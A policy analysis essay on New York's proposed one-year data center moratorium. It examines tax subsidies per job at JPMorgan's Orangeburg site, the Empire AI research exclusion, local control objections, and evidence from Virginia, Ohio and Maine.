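The $77 million leaves out any property tax savings. Under a 2017 agreement, JPMorgan makes negotiated payments in lieu of property taxes. Reinvent Albany puts these payments at about $600,000 a year and says the new deal extends the arrangement to December 2044. Kinniburgh reported in *This Data Center Is Getting a $77 Million Tax Break* (2026) that, according to Porath, the bank would probably seek updated terms when the building was closer to completion, so the final subsidy could exceed $77 million.

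The single-job figure also comes from the project documents. John Kaehny, Reinvent Albany's director, said in an interview for *$77 Million for a Single Job* (Mellins, 2026) that he at first assumed it was a typo.

The agency held a public hearing on the deal in February 2024, but nobody came, and an official closed the meeting after 20 minutes of silence. The agency approved the deal two weeks later. In 2017, when the town of Orangetown was selling JPMorgan the land, the town board planned to extend its hearing so that more residents could comment, according to Nyack News and Views (2017).

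The agency earns a 0.25% commission on large sales tax exemptions, which comes to about $2.3 million on this deal, more than its operating budget for two years. Porath denies that commissions influence the agency's decisions. The agency charges a third of the rate that Genesee County's agency does, but it has the same conflict of interest.

### One job or seventy

JPMorgan and the agency both object to judging the project by one job. The bank says more than 70 of its employees already work on the campus, according to Gomez (2026), in *JPMorgan data center tax breaks spark debate in Rockland County*. The latest report to the state lists 25 full-time workers at the first data center, compared with the five promised. The bank may be counting staff who work outside the subsidized project, but neither the bank nor the agency has explained the gap.

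In August, Reinvent Albany's *NY Taxpayers Giving at Least $321 Million to Rockland County Data Centers* (2026) expanded the count to five sites and included discounted electricity from the state-owned New York Power Authority. These deals go back to 2013 and support 298 full-time jobs. JPMorgan's two deals account for more than $112 million of the total, Khalifeh reported in *NY subsidies for Rockland County data centers top $320M, report says* (2026).

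The subsidy per job depends heavily on which jobs and deals one includes:

| What is counted | Subsidy | Permanent jobs | Subsidy per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expansion alone | $77 million | 1 | $77 million |
| Both JPMorgan buildings, jobs reported to the state | $112 million | 26 | $4.3 million |
| Both JPMorgan buildings, the bank's count | $112 million | 71 | $1.6 million |
| All five Rockland sites | $321 million | 298 | $1.1 million |

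The figure in the first row is accurate, but hiring a second person would halve it. The figures in the other rows are more informative and still very high. In its comparison, Reinvent Albany puts the subsidy for Micron's chip factory near Syracuse, one of the state's most criticized deals, at about $740,000 per job.

The $321 million is weaker evidence than the $77 million. It is a total of commitments, and companies have not claimed all of it. It also includes the power discounts, which the authority says the public does not subsidize. The report compares the $12.88 per megawatt-hour that these data centers pay with the $244 that an average household pays, but the household price includes delivery over local wires, and the data centers' price probably doesn't. News 12's *State lawmakers seek audit of Rockland IDA over data center agreements* (2026) puts the tax breaks alone at $239 million,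 which would be about $800,000 per job.

### Construction work

Porath calls cost per permanent job an outdated measure. His agency expects construction and equipment installation to create more than 1,400 temporary jobs over ten years, Gomez reported, while JPMorgan puts the expansion's construction jobs at about 150. The two figures may be consistent. If each of the agency's jobs is one year of work for one person, 1,400 of them over ten years would employ an average of 140 people at a time.

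On that reading, the deal looks much less absurd. One permanent job lasting 20 years would bring the total from 1,400 years of work to 1,420, so the county and state would give up about $54,000 for each year of work. That is still a lot of public money on top of what the employer pays, but it is within the range of subsidies that governments give.

Kaehny doubts that Rockland gets much of this work, because contractors bring crews from across the New York region and sometimes other states. He also points out that state law created these agencies to advance job opportunities, so an agency can't easily drop jobs as a criterion. Where the workers live matters more to the county than to the state, since a worker who lives in the Bronx still pays New York income tax.

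### Whether the bank would have built anyway

All these ratios are based on the assumption that the tax break caused the project. If JPMorgan would have expanded in Orangeburg anyway, the tax break created no jobs.

The agency's analysis found more than $100 million in local economic benefits. If that figure is right and JPMorgan would not have gone ahead without the tax exemption, the county gained $100 million and gave up no tax it could have collected. If JPMorgan would have gone ahead anyway, the county lost its $36.6 million share of the tax. On these figures, the county's expected gain exceeded its expected loss as long as there was at least a 27 percent chance that JPMorgan needed the exemption to go ahead.

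But "economic benefits" normally include wages and business spending as well as public revenue. The property payments of $600,000 a year total about $10 million between September 2027 and the end of 2044. If the county counts only those payments, the exemption would need a 78 percent chance of being decisive. Neither calculation includes the state's $36.6 million, which a county agency has little reason to worry about.

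The argument that the exemption was decisive is weak. JPMorgan wanted to expand on land it already owned, 25 miles from its headquarters, and explained only vaguely in its application why it needed help. It got exactly the exemption it requested. The state comptroller has found that agencies that grant such exemptions often fail to examine whether a subsidy is necessary. But Orangeburg is next to New Jersey, and CBPP, a research group in Washington that studies government budgets, reports that forty states subsidize data centers in some way. A bank choosing where to buy nearly a billion dollars of equipment would at least have compared those subsidies.

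Three state legislators and legislators-elect from Rockland have asked the comptroller to audit the agency. One of them, Senator-elect Joe Rand, said they wanted to find out "whether it worked" and were not alleging anything illegal.

### The evidence from Virginia

Virginia has more data centers than any other state, so both sides cite it as evidence. Food & Water Watch calculated that $54 million invested in a Virginia data center produces one permanent job, while the same amount invested in other projects produces 168. Thomas Meyer, an organizer at the group, described the comparison to Tuhus in *Opposition to Resource-Hungry AI Data Centers Spreads Across the U.S.*

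The ratio is plausible. Good Jobs First's *Subsidy Tracker Individual Entry* lists the first Orangeburg data center as a $425 million project. Adding about $1 billion for the expansion and dividing by 26 jobs gives roughly $55 million per job, almost the same as in Virginia. Stream's proposal in Genesee County would come to $155 million per job.

The comparison is a good reason to doubt promises of permanent jobs, but it does not measure what the public pays or receives. The $54 million is the company's own money, and most of it buys servers made elsewhere. A company that decides against a data center does not put the money into a Virginia factory with 168 workers instead. The comparison also leaves out construction jobs and taxes.

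State reviews of tax exemptions come closer to that. AI Now Institute's *Economic Development* reports that the few states that have done the calculation lose between 52 and 70 cents on every dollar of sales tax they waive for data centers. Virginia's loss is at the low end of that range. Its legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, estimated that the state gets back about 48 cents per dollar.

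Some of the industry's best evidence comes from the same auditor. In 2019 it estimated that 90 percent of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia otherwise, and in 2024 it credited data centers with about 74,000 jobs in the state, mostly from construction. These findings are compatible with the 48 cents. An exemption can attract a great deal of investment and still cost the state money, because the state collects only a small part of the resulting wages in taxes. A voter who cares about employment might accept that loss, but the jobs figure does not account for what else Virginia could do with the revenue it waives, which CBPP puts at more than $1 billion a year.

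Local governments can gain much more than the state. The auditor found that data centers supplied up to 31 percent of local revenue in Virginia's most developed markets. This is probably the best argument for wanting a data center, but it depends on Virginia's counties taxing business computers every year as property. New York taxes land and buildings but not the servers inside them. Prince William County's rate is $3.70 per $100 of assessed value, according to AI Now Institute. At that rate, the tax on $916 million of equipment would be almost $34 million in the first year, before any allowance for depreciation.

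The sales tax is therefore a New York community's main chance to tax the most valuable part of a data center, and Rockland County waived it. Porath says data centers there have paid more than $11 million in property taxes over five years. At $600,000 a year, JPMorgan would have paid about $3 million of that, so he is presumably including other companies. The money is useful to a school district, but it is far less than Virginia's counties collect.

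Illinois has tried to guarantee some employment through its exemption. To qualify, a data center must bring at least $250 million in investment and 20 full-time jobs, according to the state's economic development department (DCEO). JPMorgan's expansion would easily meet the investment requirement but not the jobs requirement.

### When nobody else wants the site

Garofalo and Adelson consider jobs and revenue the most persuasive argument against a moratorium. They reply that it wrongly assumes that the only alternative to a data center is no development. They argue that other projects can bring more long-term jobs and more business for local suppliers, while data centers are "large, noisy, boxes that don't attract other businesses".

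This reply is strong where land and power are in demand, but weaker for the first JPMorgan building. The site was part of a former psychiatric hospital, with decaying buildings full of asbestos, and it generated no property tax. JPMorgan bought 60 acres from the town for $7.5 million and says it spent more than $80 million on cleaning up the site. The total is almost $1.5 million an acre, which few factories or warehouses could afford. A housing developer might have paid that much for land so close to Manhattan, but housing would not have brought many permanent jobs either. The reported cleanup cost is also more than twice the $36.7 million in tax breaks that the bank received through 2024.

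The expansion is different because by 2024 the land was clean and JPMorgan owned it, so no other employer could have bid for it. The bank also had a data center next door, which made the site an obvious place to build. The lack of other bidders was a good reason to let JPMorgan build there, but it did little to justify a subsidy unless the bank was seriously considering another site.

Some opponents would accept leaving a site unused instead of building a data center there. DataBank wants to build a second data center in Orangeburg, on land overlooking a drinking water reservoir. Ben Murray, a researcher at Food & Water Watch, told Kinniburgh that leaving the land unused would probably be better because of the strain on infrastructure. Leaving even a derelict site unused can be better if the data center would use up grid capacity that a later employer would need. Orangetown adopted its own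 moratorium on 25 August, but it exempts DataBank's pending plan, according to *Hudson Valley residents dissatisfied with data center moratorium* (Guerra, 2026).

A year's pause would help a town find a better use for a site only if someone used the year to look for one, and the bill doesn't require or fund that search.

### The building trades

Construction unions have little reason to care whether a data center's jobs are permanent, because their members' careers consist of one temporary job after another. The 1,400 years of work in Orangeburg matter far more to an electrician than the one permanent job.

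The trades therefore tried to stop the bill in June, although Ed Nadeau of the pipe trades objected only to its pause. The bill's wage and apprenticeship rules would mostly benefit union members. Matthew Aracich, head of Long Island's building trades council, opposed a one-year moratorium in July, two days after Hochul signed her order. He argued in *Debate data centers on facts, not moratoriums* (Aracich, 2026) that the state already has regulatory safeguards and that a halt would put Long Island at a disadvantage. Contractors also objected to the order, and one said it "sends a hell of a message" in *New York contractors decry state's data center moratorium, the nation's first* (Thibault, 2026).

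The building trades would lose more work under the bill than under Governor Hochul's order because the bill has a lower threshold. NYISO lists the JPMorgan site at about 32 megawatts. A new data center of that size would fall under the bill's pause but not under Hochul's, which starts at 50 megawatts. The bill would not stop the JPMorgan expansion itself, since construction has already begun.

A pause mostly postpones construction work if developers wait, and eliminates it if they leave. Even a postponement hurts someone who is out of work that year. But the argument from construction jobs applies to almost any large project, including power lines and housing, and it does little to settle whether the state should favor data centers with tax breaks.

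Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers as increasingly divided over data centers, and suggests that public opposition gives construction unions leverage to demand safety and job protections from AI companies. Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* describes building trades unions joining businesses to seek "common-sense" regulation. Kaehny would expect public employees' unions to oppose the subsidies, since tax breaks shrink the budget that pays their members, but he says they have resisted little.

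### Ending the subsidies without stopping construction

Reinvent Albany does not oppose data centers. Alex Camarda, who handles its policy work, told News 12 that companies should be free to build them but not with taxpayers' money. The group supports a separate proposal, the Stop Subsidizing Data Centers Act, sponsored by Sen. Rachel May and Assemblymember Kelles.

The first version would have capped an industrial development agency's aid at $500,000 per job and barred it for projects using more than 100 megawatts. Reinvent Albany's *Support for Bill Banning Data Center Subsidies* describes a much stricter amended version, with a cap of $25,000 per job, no aid for data centers that can use more than 20 megawatts, and a requirement to recover the money from companies that miss their job targets within five years. The amended version would also end most discounted state power for data centers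 and make DEC the lead agency for projects above 50 megawatts, which would remove the conflict of interest in Genesee County's review.

Under the first version, JPMorgan's expansion could have received $500,000 for its one job. Under the amended version, it would get nothing if the state counted the whole 32-megawatt site, and $25,000 if the state counted only a smaller new building. Kaehny has also suggested a simpler rule that would stop local agencies from waiving state sales tax. That would have cut the Orangeburg exemption roughly in half, and the county could still have waived its own share.

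Three states have paused tax breaks while letting developers build. Arizona's and Ohio's pauses are fairly broad, while Oregon's covers only its largest data center subsidy, according to Garofalo and Adelson. The policy addresses the building trades' main complaint because nobody has to stop work, and it brings in revenue if developers keep coming. It also tests whether companies need the exemption, which Rockland's agency never seriously asked, since a company that builds without it evidently did not need it.

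If the Virginia auditor's 90 percent estimate is right, though, ending an exemption could keep away more data centers than a one-year pause would, and the trades would lose the work in either case. The estimate comes from a period when fewer states offered similar deals and companies needed computing power less urgently, so it may not hold now. It may also apply better to AI companies than to banks, which need some of their computers near Wall Street.

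Ending subsidies also wouldn't resolve the other disputes, since paying full sales tax doesn't reduce a data center's noise or its effect on electricity prices. JPMorgan would keep its exemption even under Hochul's planned repeal, unless the new law applied to agreements already signed.

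## Local control and Albany politics: the objection from Chautauqua County

Two Republicans from Chautauqua County, on Lake Erie at the western end of New York, voted against the moratorium bill. Assemblymember Andrew Molitor and Sen. George Borrello both argued that local governments should decide. Within the county, the city of Dunkirk might welcome a data center. A redevelopment company called Genover has bought a closed power plant there that once belonged to the energy company NRG. In the nearby town of Portland, many residents object to a cannabis company's plan to build a data center on a former golf course, according to Chautauqua Today's *Borrello Opposes Year-Long Pause on New Data Centers* (2026).

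The Post-Journal, a Jamestown newspaper, has reported their arguments at length. Its editorials are more sympathetic to a pause than either legislator is.

### The Dunkirk power plant

News of the Dunkirk sale broke on 1 June, the day Gonzalez and Barrett introduced the combined bill. The Post-Journal's *State likely to pass data center moratorium* (2026) pointed out that Genover had cited an old power station in Hammond, Indiana, that is now a data center on Lake Michigan. A 2021 reuse study for the city and county had listed a data center as a possible use for the Dunkirk plant. In June, Genover had not said what it would build there.

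On the Assembly floor, Molitor asked whether the bill made an exception for brownfields, which are abandoned or contaminated industrial sites. It does not. The closest provision in the text published by the New York State Senate requires DEC to study whether data centers are reusing old "publicly-owned" property, and the Dunkirk plant is privately owned.

The case for a brownfield exception is reasonable, because an old power plant usually has heavy transmission lines already and reusing it takes no farmland. But a data center in Dunkirk would raise wholesale electricity prices as much as one of the same size in a nearby cornfield. The exception therefore addresses concerns about land much better than concerns about the grid.

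The pause alone would probably do Dunkirk little harm. Genover had just bought the plant and still had to plan and prepare the site. If Hochul signed the bill on 20 December, DEC could issue permits again a year later, quite possibly before Genover had a tenant. The lasting rules would matter more, because they would make a large data center more expensive to build but also require it to pay for benefits in Dunkirk.

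The Post-Journal's editorial *County may get caught up in state's data center questions* (10 June 2026) said the state should investigate concerns before anyone put a data center so close to the lake and a neighborhood. It also cited "millions of financial reasons" for one, since Dunkirk has serious budget problems and NRG used to contribute heavily to the county's finances. A data center might not replace that money, because New York does not tax servers as property. In Orangeburg, JPMorgan pays only about $600,000 a year in place of property taxes.

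Rolland Kidder was much more critical of the Legislature in a signed commentary, The Post-Journal's *The politics of data centers* (2026). He accused Albany of putting off anything controversial and said one year could easily become ten. Extending the pause would take another law, because the bill ends it on a fixed date. Kidder also suggested combining a data center with gas generation in Dunkirk and was sure that residents would support it. He gave no evidence of that support, and the reaction in Portland is a reason to doubt it. A gas plant would also face the state's resistance to new gas generation whether or not the bill became law.

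By 23 July the newspaper had provisionally accepted a pause. In The Post-Journal's *State's data center moratorium is reasonable* (2026), it called Hochul's order reasonable "for now" but worried that the state might never lift it. A week earlier, a news article, The Post-Journal's *Hochul to sign less restrictive data center delay* (2026), had reported that Hochul chose not to sign the Legislature's bill. That was wrong, because the Legislature had not yet sent it to her.

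### What Empire AI is

Molitor's sharpest argument was that the state would stop towns from accepting data centers while building its own, which he called "what's good for me but not for thee". The word "hypocritical" comes from the headline of the Post-Journal article that quotes him, *Molitor*.

The state project he meant is Empire AI, a research consortium that Hochul launched in 2024. It has ten public and private member institutions and more than $500 million in public and private funding, according to the University at Buffalo (2026). The members share a supercomputer in Buffalo. By late 2025, more than 500 researchers had used it or planned to use it on over 130 projects, according to HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025). The University at Buffalo's projects include drug discovery and wildfire prediction.

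On 19 November Hochul broke ground on a permanent home for the Empire AI consortium on the University at Buffalo's North Campus. The 46,000-square-foot building should open in late summer 2028, according to the university's *Breaking ground on Empire AI's permanent home* (2026). BTPM's *Ground broken for Empire AI site on UB's North Campus* (2026) reported Hochul as saying that the initiative aims for good, not profit.

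The building is small compared with the data centers in the current dispute. It will support up to 15 megawatts of computing, according to Buffalo Rising's *Local Contractors Wanted for $74.5 Million Empire AI Project at UB* (2026), and Govly's contract notice, *Construction Manager at Risk Sought for Empire AI Research Data Center* (2026), calls for at least 5 megawatts at launch. Stream's proposed data center in Genesee County would draw 33 times the 15-megawatt maximum.

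### Whether the bill exempts it

Molitor told the Assembly that the state could build a data center "as long as it's under an Empire AI project". The bill does not mention Empire AI. It excludes any research facility that a "public research institution" majority-owns, operates or otherwise controls, but does not define "public research institution".

The State University of New York (SUNY), which includes the Buffalo campus, would surely qualify. But the developer is a separate organization, Empire AI Consortium Inc. In December 2025 SUNY's trustees authorized a ground lease that would let the consortium build and operate the center on university land, according to a contract record from CivicIQ (2025). The exclusion would apply only if the consortium counted as a public research institution despite its private members, or if SUNY controlled the facility. The bill's definition of control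 includes the power to direct a facility's management through a contract, so the terms of the lease could determine whether the exclusion applies.

None of this matters for the pause, because the project's 15 megawatts is below the 20-megawatt threshold. Cooling and other equipment will add to the 15 megawatts of computing, but they would have to add 5 megawatts to reach the threshold. That is unlikely because the university expects the building to be among the country's most efficient, with outside air doing most of the cooling. Construction has also begun, which would probably exempt the project.

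The exclusion matters more for the lasting rules. If the center averaged 70 percent of 15 megawatts, it would use about 92,000 megawatt-hours a year. Without the exclusion, it would have to get about 31,000 megawatt-hours a year from renewable sources starting in 2030, and about 83,000 starting in 2040.

### Whether research deserves different treatment

The table compares four new data centers that have not started construction, assuming that the two research centers qualify for the exclusion.

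| Data center | One-year pause | Renewable power and labor rules |
|---|---|---|
| Private, 15 MW | No | Yes |
| Public research, 15 MW | No | No |
| Private, 30 MW | Yes | Yes |
| Public research, 30 MW | No | No |

Molitor's charge is weak against Empire AI's building, because a company could also get DEC permits for a 15-megawatt data center during the pause, including in Dunkirk. It is much stronger against the exclusion itself, which has no size limit. A university could build a 30-megawatt research center during the pause, but a company could not get a permit for an identical building next door, even though it would make the same fan noise and put the same load on the grid.

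A public purpose can still justify some difference in treatment. The state may reasonably accept more noise or higher electricity prices for medical research than for a company's chatbot. Public research institutions are also few and unlikely to ask for thousands of megawatts, so exempting them from the pause puts little strain on the grid. Hochul's order similarly exempts hospitals, research centers and education facilities, according to BTPM (2026).

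The case for exempting research centers from the lasting rules is weaker. The university plans to heat campus buildings with the new center's waste heat, which the bill's efficiency goals are meant to encourage. Renewable power might cost researchers more, but companies would also pay more. Lawmakers could answer much of Molitor's complaint by keeping the research exclusion for the pause and dropping it for the rules on energy and wages.

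Molitor also complained that New York would use AI and cloud services without letting the companies that provide them build in the state. Kidder similarly wrote that nobody who voted for the bill had given up a cell phone. But New York already has more than a hundred data centers, and the bill would not close any of them. The complaint is also in tension with local control. If it is unfair for a state to use data centers but refuse to host them, it is just as unfair for a town such as Portland to do so.

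### Who should decide

Borrello gave local control as his main reason for voting no. He also doubted that a year's delay would achieve anything and warned it could kill a project that would pay for water systems or other improvements, as WBEN's *State lawmakers entertain moratorium on data centers* reported.

In the same interview he called the fear of higher electricity rates a "myth", because northern Virginia has about 550 data centers and, he said, rates half as high as New York's. This comparison proves little, because Virginia's electricity can be cheaper for many reasons and could still be cheaper after data centers had raised its price. Studies of rate changes up to 2024 are better evidence and mostly support Borrello, but PJM's capacity prices since then do not. He also suspects that China is behind much of the opposition, an idea that Turner Lee and West reject. A proposal to put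 a data center on the local golf course is enough to explain the opposition in Portland.

Towns would keep their zoning powers under the bill, so they would lose less authority than the phrase "local control" implies. The burden would fall on towns that want a large data center and would have to wait a year for it.

There may not be many towns that want data centers. At least 20 New York communities have their own moratoriums, some lasting three years, according to *Data Centers in New York* by the law firm Cuddy & Feder. The firm thinks most of these are reactions to residents' anger, meant to keep data centers out rather than to plan for them. If so, leaving the decision to towns would not necessarily get more data centers built. St. Lawrence County, where a developer has proposed the 635-megawatt project near Massena, passed a resolution on 1 June that affirmed local authority and urged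 its towns to consider moratoriums, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026).

Some local officials want the state to step in. Democratic legislators told Newsday they acted after hearing from local governments that felt overwhelmed. Sen. Rachel May, who also sponsors the bill to end data center subsidies, voted for the moratorium so that developers could not "steamroll local governments". Her example in *Senator May Votes for a One-Year Statewide Moratorium on New Data Centers* was the 300-megawatt proposal in Lysander. Austin Tylec, the mayor of North Tonawanda, near Buffalo, told WBEN that a statewide pause made sense even though his city already had its own. He said developers seemed to be looking at old industrial sites and power plants everywhere.

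A statewide pause has advantages over 20 local ones. A town board may have little technical staff, while the developer has engineers and lawyers. A developer that one town turns away can also try the next town, and a data center there may still affect the first town's roads and electricity prices. But Tylec mainly complains about fan noise from a data center that has run for almost five years, and a ban on new permits would not make it quieter. He said one company was considering replacing some fans with closed-loop water cooling, which he expected to help.

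The grid is the best reason not to leave the decision entirely to towns, and Molitor partly concedes this. He told the Assembly that the bill was an admission that the grid was in "a seriously bad place". He argued that with more power plants and better transmission lines, the state could rely on local governments and the State Environmental Quality Review Act (SEQRA), which requires public agencies to study a project's effects before approving it. That may be right for a stronger grid, but on today's grid, a town board in Chautauqua County could approve a data center that raised prices for people across the state who never voted for the board. SEQRA would not necessarily prevent this, because the agency in charge of a review may want the project, as in Genesee County.

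New York already limits local control over energy by letting a state office override local restrictions on large wind and solar farms if it finds them unreasonably burdensome. The moratorium would instead override towns that want to allow data centers. The Post-Journal's July editorial called Hochul's order legally no different from the moratoriums that towns have placed on solar farms and battery storage. The comparison applies better to the moratorium bill than to the order, since a legislature would enact the bill, much as a town board enacts a local law.

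Lawmakers could let a host community's board vote to lift the pause for a particular site if NYISO found that the grid had enough capacity. That would meet most of Borrello's objection and could help Dunkirk. It would not help neighboring towns, which might bear some of the noise and traffic without getting a vote. The bill doesn't include this option, but a chapter amendment could add it.

### The November election

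Every seat in the Legislature was on the ballot in November. Bloomberg Government's *New York Moving One-Year Pause on Data Centers* (2026) described lawmakers in June as "election-wary". Democrats acknowledged they needed to address voters' concerns before the election, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* (2026). Hochul resisted a moratorium in May but later made her own pause central to her campaign, as Campbell reported in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026).

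The Democrats who lead the Legislature said the state needed to act because residents as well as local governments felt overwhelmed by the rapid growth in data centers, Newsday reported. Legislators are supposed to respond to such worries, and an approaching election gives them a strong reason to do so. The Republicans who voted no were also up for election, and some of their voters wanted a pause. *'An important first step'* (Beam, 2026) reports that residents in Portland said they were relieved when Hochul announced her pause.

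The election also doesn't fully explain the bill. Krueger and Kelles had proposed a longer moratorium in February, before the issue peaked. Building trades unions, whose support many Democrats want in an election year, opposed the pause. Legislators who only wanted to cast a popular vote before November would not have needed to include annual checks on renewable power or separate water rates.

Electoral pressure may still have affected which parts of the bill come first. The pause is easy to explain to voters and starts the day the governor signs. The new electricity rates, which would do more about household bills, do not have to be fully in place until June 2030.

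## Whether a pause drives investment away: Maine, cryptocurrency mining and fracking

Khara Boender, state policy director at the Data Center Coalition, the industry's main lobbying group, warned in June that a moratorium would "send a signal that the state is closed for business", Dalban reported. Construction unions told lawmakers that data centers would keep going elsewhere long after the moratorium ended, according to Newsday.

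Three earlier cases provide some evidence. In April 2026 Maine's governor vetoed a data center moratorium to protect a single project. New York stopped issuing some permits for cryptocurrency mining in 2022 and let the halt expire in 2024. The state's review of fracking, which began in 2008, ended in a permanent ban.

### Why a short pause might do lasting damage

Jeffrey Depp makes the fullest free-market case in Truth on the Market. He argues that stopping a data center in one state doesn't reduce demand for cloud computing and AI, so the developer will build in another state and pay taxes there. A developer also has to line up land, fiber, a grid connection, equipment, builders and customers at about the same time. If a delay disrupts one of these, the project can collapse.

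Suppose a cloud company needs 100 megawatts by 2029 and is choosing between a site near Syracuse and one in Ohio. A year's wait for permits in New York might lead it to choose Ohio. When the company needs another 100 megawatts a few years later, it may well build next to its first data center, as JPMorgan did in Orangeburg. New York would then lose both projects, the second long after the pause ended.

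Graham Coates, a partner at the law firm Holland & Knight, said New York's projects "all need to be built as quickly as possible", according to Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk*. The Lexington Institute expects that even a one-year pause would put the state "at the back of the line".

Some critics worry more about the bill's lasting rules. Awesome Capital's *NY set to pass one-year pause on data centers* (2026), a blog's copy of a New York Post story, quotes Assemblymember Phil Palmesano, a Republican, as saying that data centers will not come if the state tells them they can't use natural gas. He added that the chipmaker Micron would not have come to New York under a strict renewable power requirement. The bill does not ban gas, and data centers could meet its renewable power requirements through contracts. Micron has set a goal of running its New York factory on renewable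 electricity, but it can drop a goal much more easily than a legal duty. Still, Palmesano is right that a developer choosing a site for 20 years should care more about the lasting rules than about the pause.

Depp also objects to rules that single out one industry. A chemical plant that draws 450 megawatts can strain the grid as much as a data center that draws the same amount. This is a fair objection to the pause, which would not apply to the chip factories and hydrogen plants in New York's queue. It is weaker against the hearings, because data center developers have been unusually secretive.

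Twenty-one organizations, including the Data Center Coalition and the Long Island Association, a regional business group, opposed the three-year version of the moratorium in the Capital Region Chamber's *Memo in Opposition to S9144 A10141 data center moratorium* (2026). They asked the state to keep approving data centers while it studied their effects on energy, the environment and the economy. They also noted that data centers' electricity use rose only 6 percent from 2010 to 2018, while their computing output rose 550 percent. Those figures predate the AI boom, so they are a poor guide to the demand New York now faces. Several signers, including National Grid and the nuclear plant owner Constellation, sell or deliver electricity and stand to gain from large new customers.

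The business groups may accept less than a veto. In the Post story, a Business Council spokesperson said the group would seek "reasonable changes through chapter amendments or a veto". Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies, asked for a veto but praised the Public Service Commission's work on grid costs.

### What companies already put up with

Garofalo and Adelson report that the Data Center Coalition gave similar warnings in Illinois and Colorado. They reply that companies already deal with different state rules on taxes, labor and land use, and fight to keep the differences that benefit them. They add that a state loses less than the industry implies when a data center goes elsewhere, because data centers rarely draw other employers.

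The first reply is a good answer to the complaint about a "patchwork" of rules but a weaker answer to objections against a halt. A company can adjust to a higher wage or a stricter noise limit and still build, but if a state issues no permits, the company can only wait or leave.

If the second reply is right, the loss would be smaller but would not disappear. Construction workers would still lose jobs, and a rural county could lose payments worth hundreds of millions of dollars, as in Genesee County. But the state would avoid some costs, including tax exemptions and higher wholesale power prices. If the data center moved just over the border, New York would still face some of the price increases, because it trades power with its neighbors.

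The most direct evidence that developers may wait out a pause comes from AEP Ohio, a utility that paused new data centers for two years. The pause ended with special terms that require data centers to pay for most of the power they reserve, even if they do not use it. After the terms took effect, requests fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000. Many of the projects that dropped out were probably speculative, and the remaining 13,000 megawatts exceeded New York's entire queue of large customers. However, central Ohio was already a major data center market, unlike upstate New York.

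Developers who leave New York may also find fewer states to go to. Fourteen other states were considering pauses in June, Newsday reported. The Rockefeller Institute of Government lists bills with thresholds from 100 megawatts in Oklahoma and Minnesota down to 1 megawatt in Virginia, the industry's largest market. Gov. Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, called for banning new AI data centers in rural neighborhoods, according to Axios, and froze grid approvals in August.

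Most of these bills will probably fail, and some states still compete for data centers. But Paul Bologna, a Republican Assemblymember from the Buffalo area, overstated the contrast with New York when he said in June that other states "are not waiting".

### The lead over China

In the Washington Examiner essay *Data center bans don’t protect communities. They paralyze them* (2026), the researcher Robert Mayo warns that each month of delay pushes investment toward China, Europe and the Middle East. He quotes Sen. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, who said of the proposed national freeze, "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China."

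This argument conflicts with the claim that New York's data centers would go to other states. If a company builds in Pennsylvania instead of New York, the United States still gets the computing power. The country loses out only if the company builds abroad, builds later or doesn't build at all.

New York is also a small part of the American market. NYISO forecasts at most 2,880 megawatts from its queue by 2040, less than a tenth of what developers have announced in Texas. Delaying some of New York's projects by a year would hardly change the balance with China.

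Garofalo and Adelson respond that the United States has ten times as many data centers as Britain or Germany, the next closest countries by their count. That figure is not very informative, because it counts a small server building the same as a 500-megawatt campus. Mayo himself reports that the United States has 54 percent of the world's hyperscale data centers, which is better evidence that the American lead is large.

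The China argument is stronger if many states pause at once. Gonzalez, the bill's Senate sponsor, told Axios that Hochul's order will "certainly support" other governors considering similar measures. A national halt, such as the one Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed, would leave developers nowhere in the country to build. A critic could reasonably oppose New York's bill for fear of that outcome, but the direct effect of a one-year pause in New York would be very small.

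### Maine's veto and the mill in Jay

Maine's bill, LD 307, would have stopped state and municipal permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027. It would also have created a 13-member council to report on the industry by February 2027, giving lawmakers nine months to act before permits resumed. Under New York's bill, DEC's report would instead be due six months after the pause ended.

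Gov. Janet Mills vetoed LD 307 because it had no exemption for a $550 million data center at the former Androscoggin paper mill in Jay, which closed in 2023. In her veto letter (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026), she called a moratorium "appropriate" and wrote that she would have signed the bill with the exemption. She expected the project to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. It would reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment, and the town had worked on it for two years. Lawmakers sustained the veto the following week (Office of the Governor of Maine, *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*).

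Tony McDonald, the mill's developer, had said the moratorium would effectively kill the project and that work would begin in July. Sentinel Data Centers, the planned operator, pulled out seven weeks after the veto. NHPR's *Developer halts plans for data center at former Jay paper mill* (2026) reports the town manager's account, which includes no reason for Sentinel's decision.

The industry could still blame the moratorium. McGuireWoods' *Maine’s Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* (2026) had warned developers everywhere to pay attention to the bill even though Mills had vetoed it. The trade magazine Site Selection's *Maine Shutdown 2.0* attributes Sentinel's exit to opposition to data centers and "understandably cold feet". But Sentinel stayed in the project while the moratorium was still a threat and left after the threat had passed.

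Taxes may also have mattered. On the day of the veto, Mills signed a separate law that excluded data centers from Maine's property tax exemption for business equipment. Losing the exemption could have added a large cost to a building full of servers. Without a statement from Sentinel, there is no good way to choose among these explanations.

The promised benefits were uncertain too. Rep. Melanie Sachs, who sponsored LD 307, called them "overstated at best" in Maine Morning Star's *Jay data center on hold indefinitely as company backs out* (2026). A rough comparison supports her. At the Virginia rate of one permanent job for every $54 million invested, a $550 million data center would employ about 10 people. At the rate of JPMorgan's first Orangeburg building, which cost $425 million and reportedly employs 25 people, it would employ about 32. Both figures are far below 100, although Sentinel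 planned to rent space to other companies, whose staff might also have worked there.

The developer helped organize support for the project. O'Connor (2026) reported in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'* that emails show the developer asked for local letters of support to give Mills "cover" for the veto. Officials who write letters on request may sincerely support a project, but a governor deciding on an exemption should give such letters less weight than a signed customer contract or a loan.

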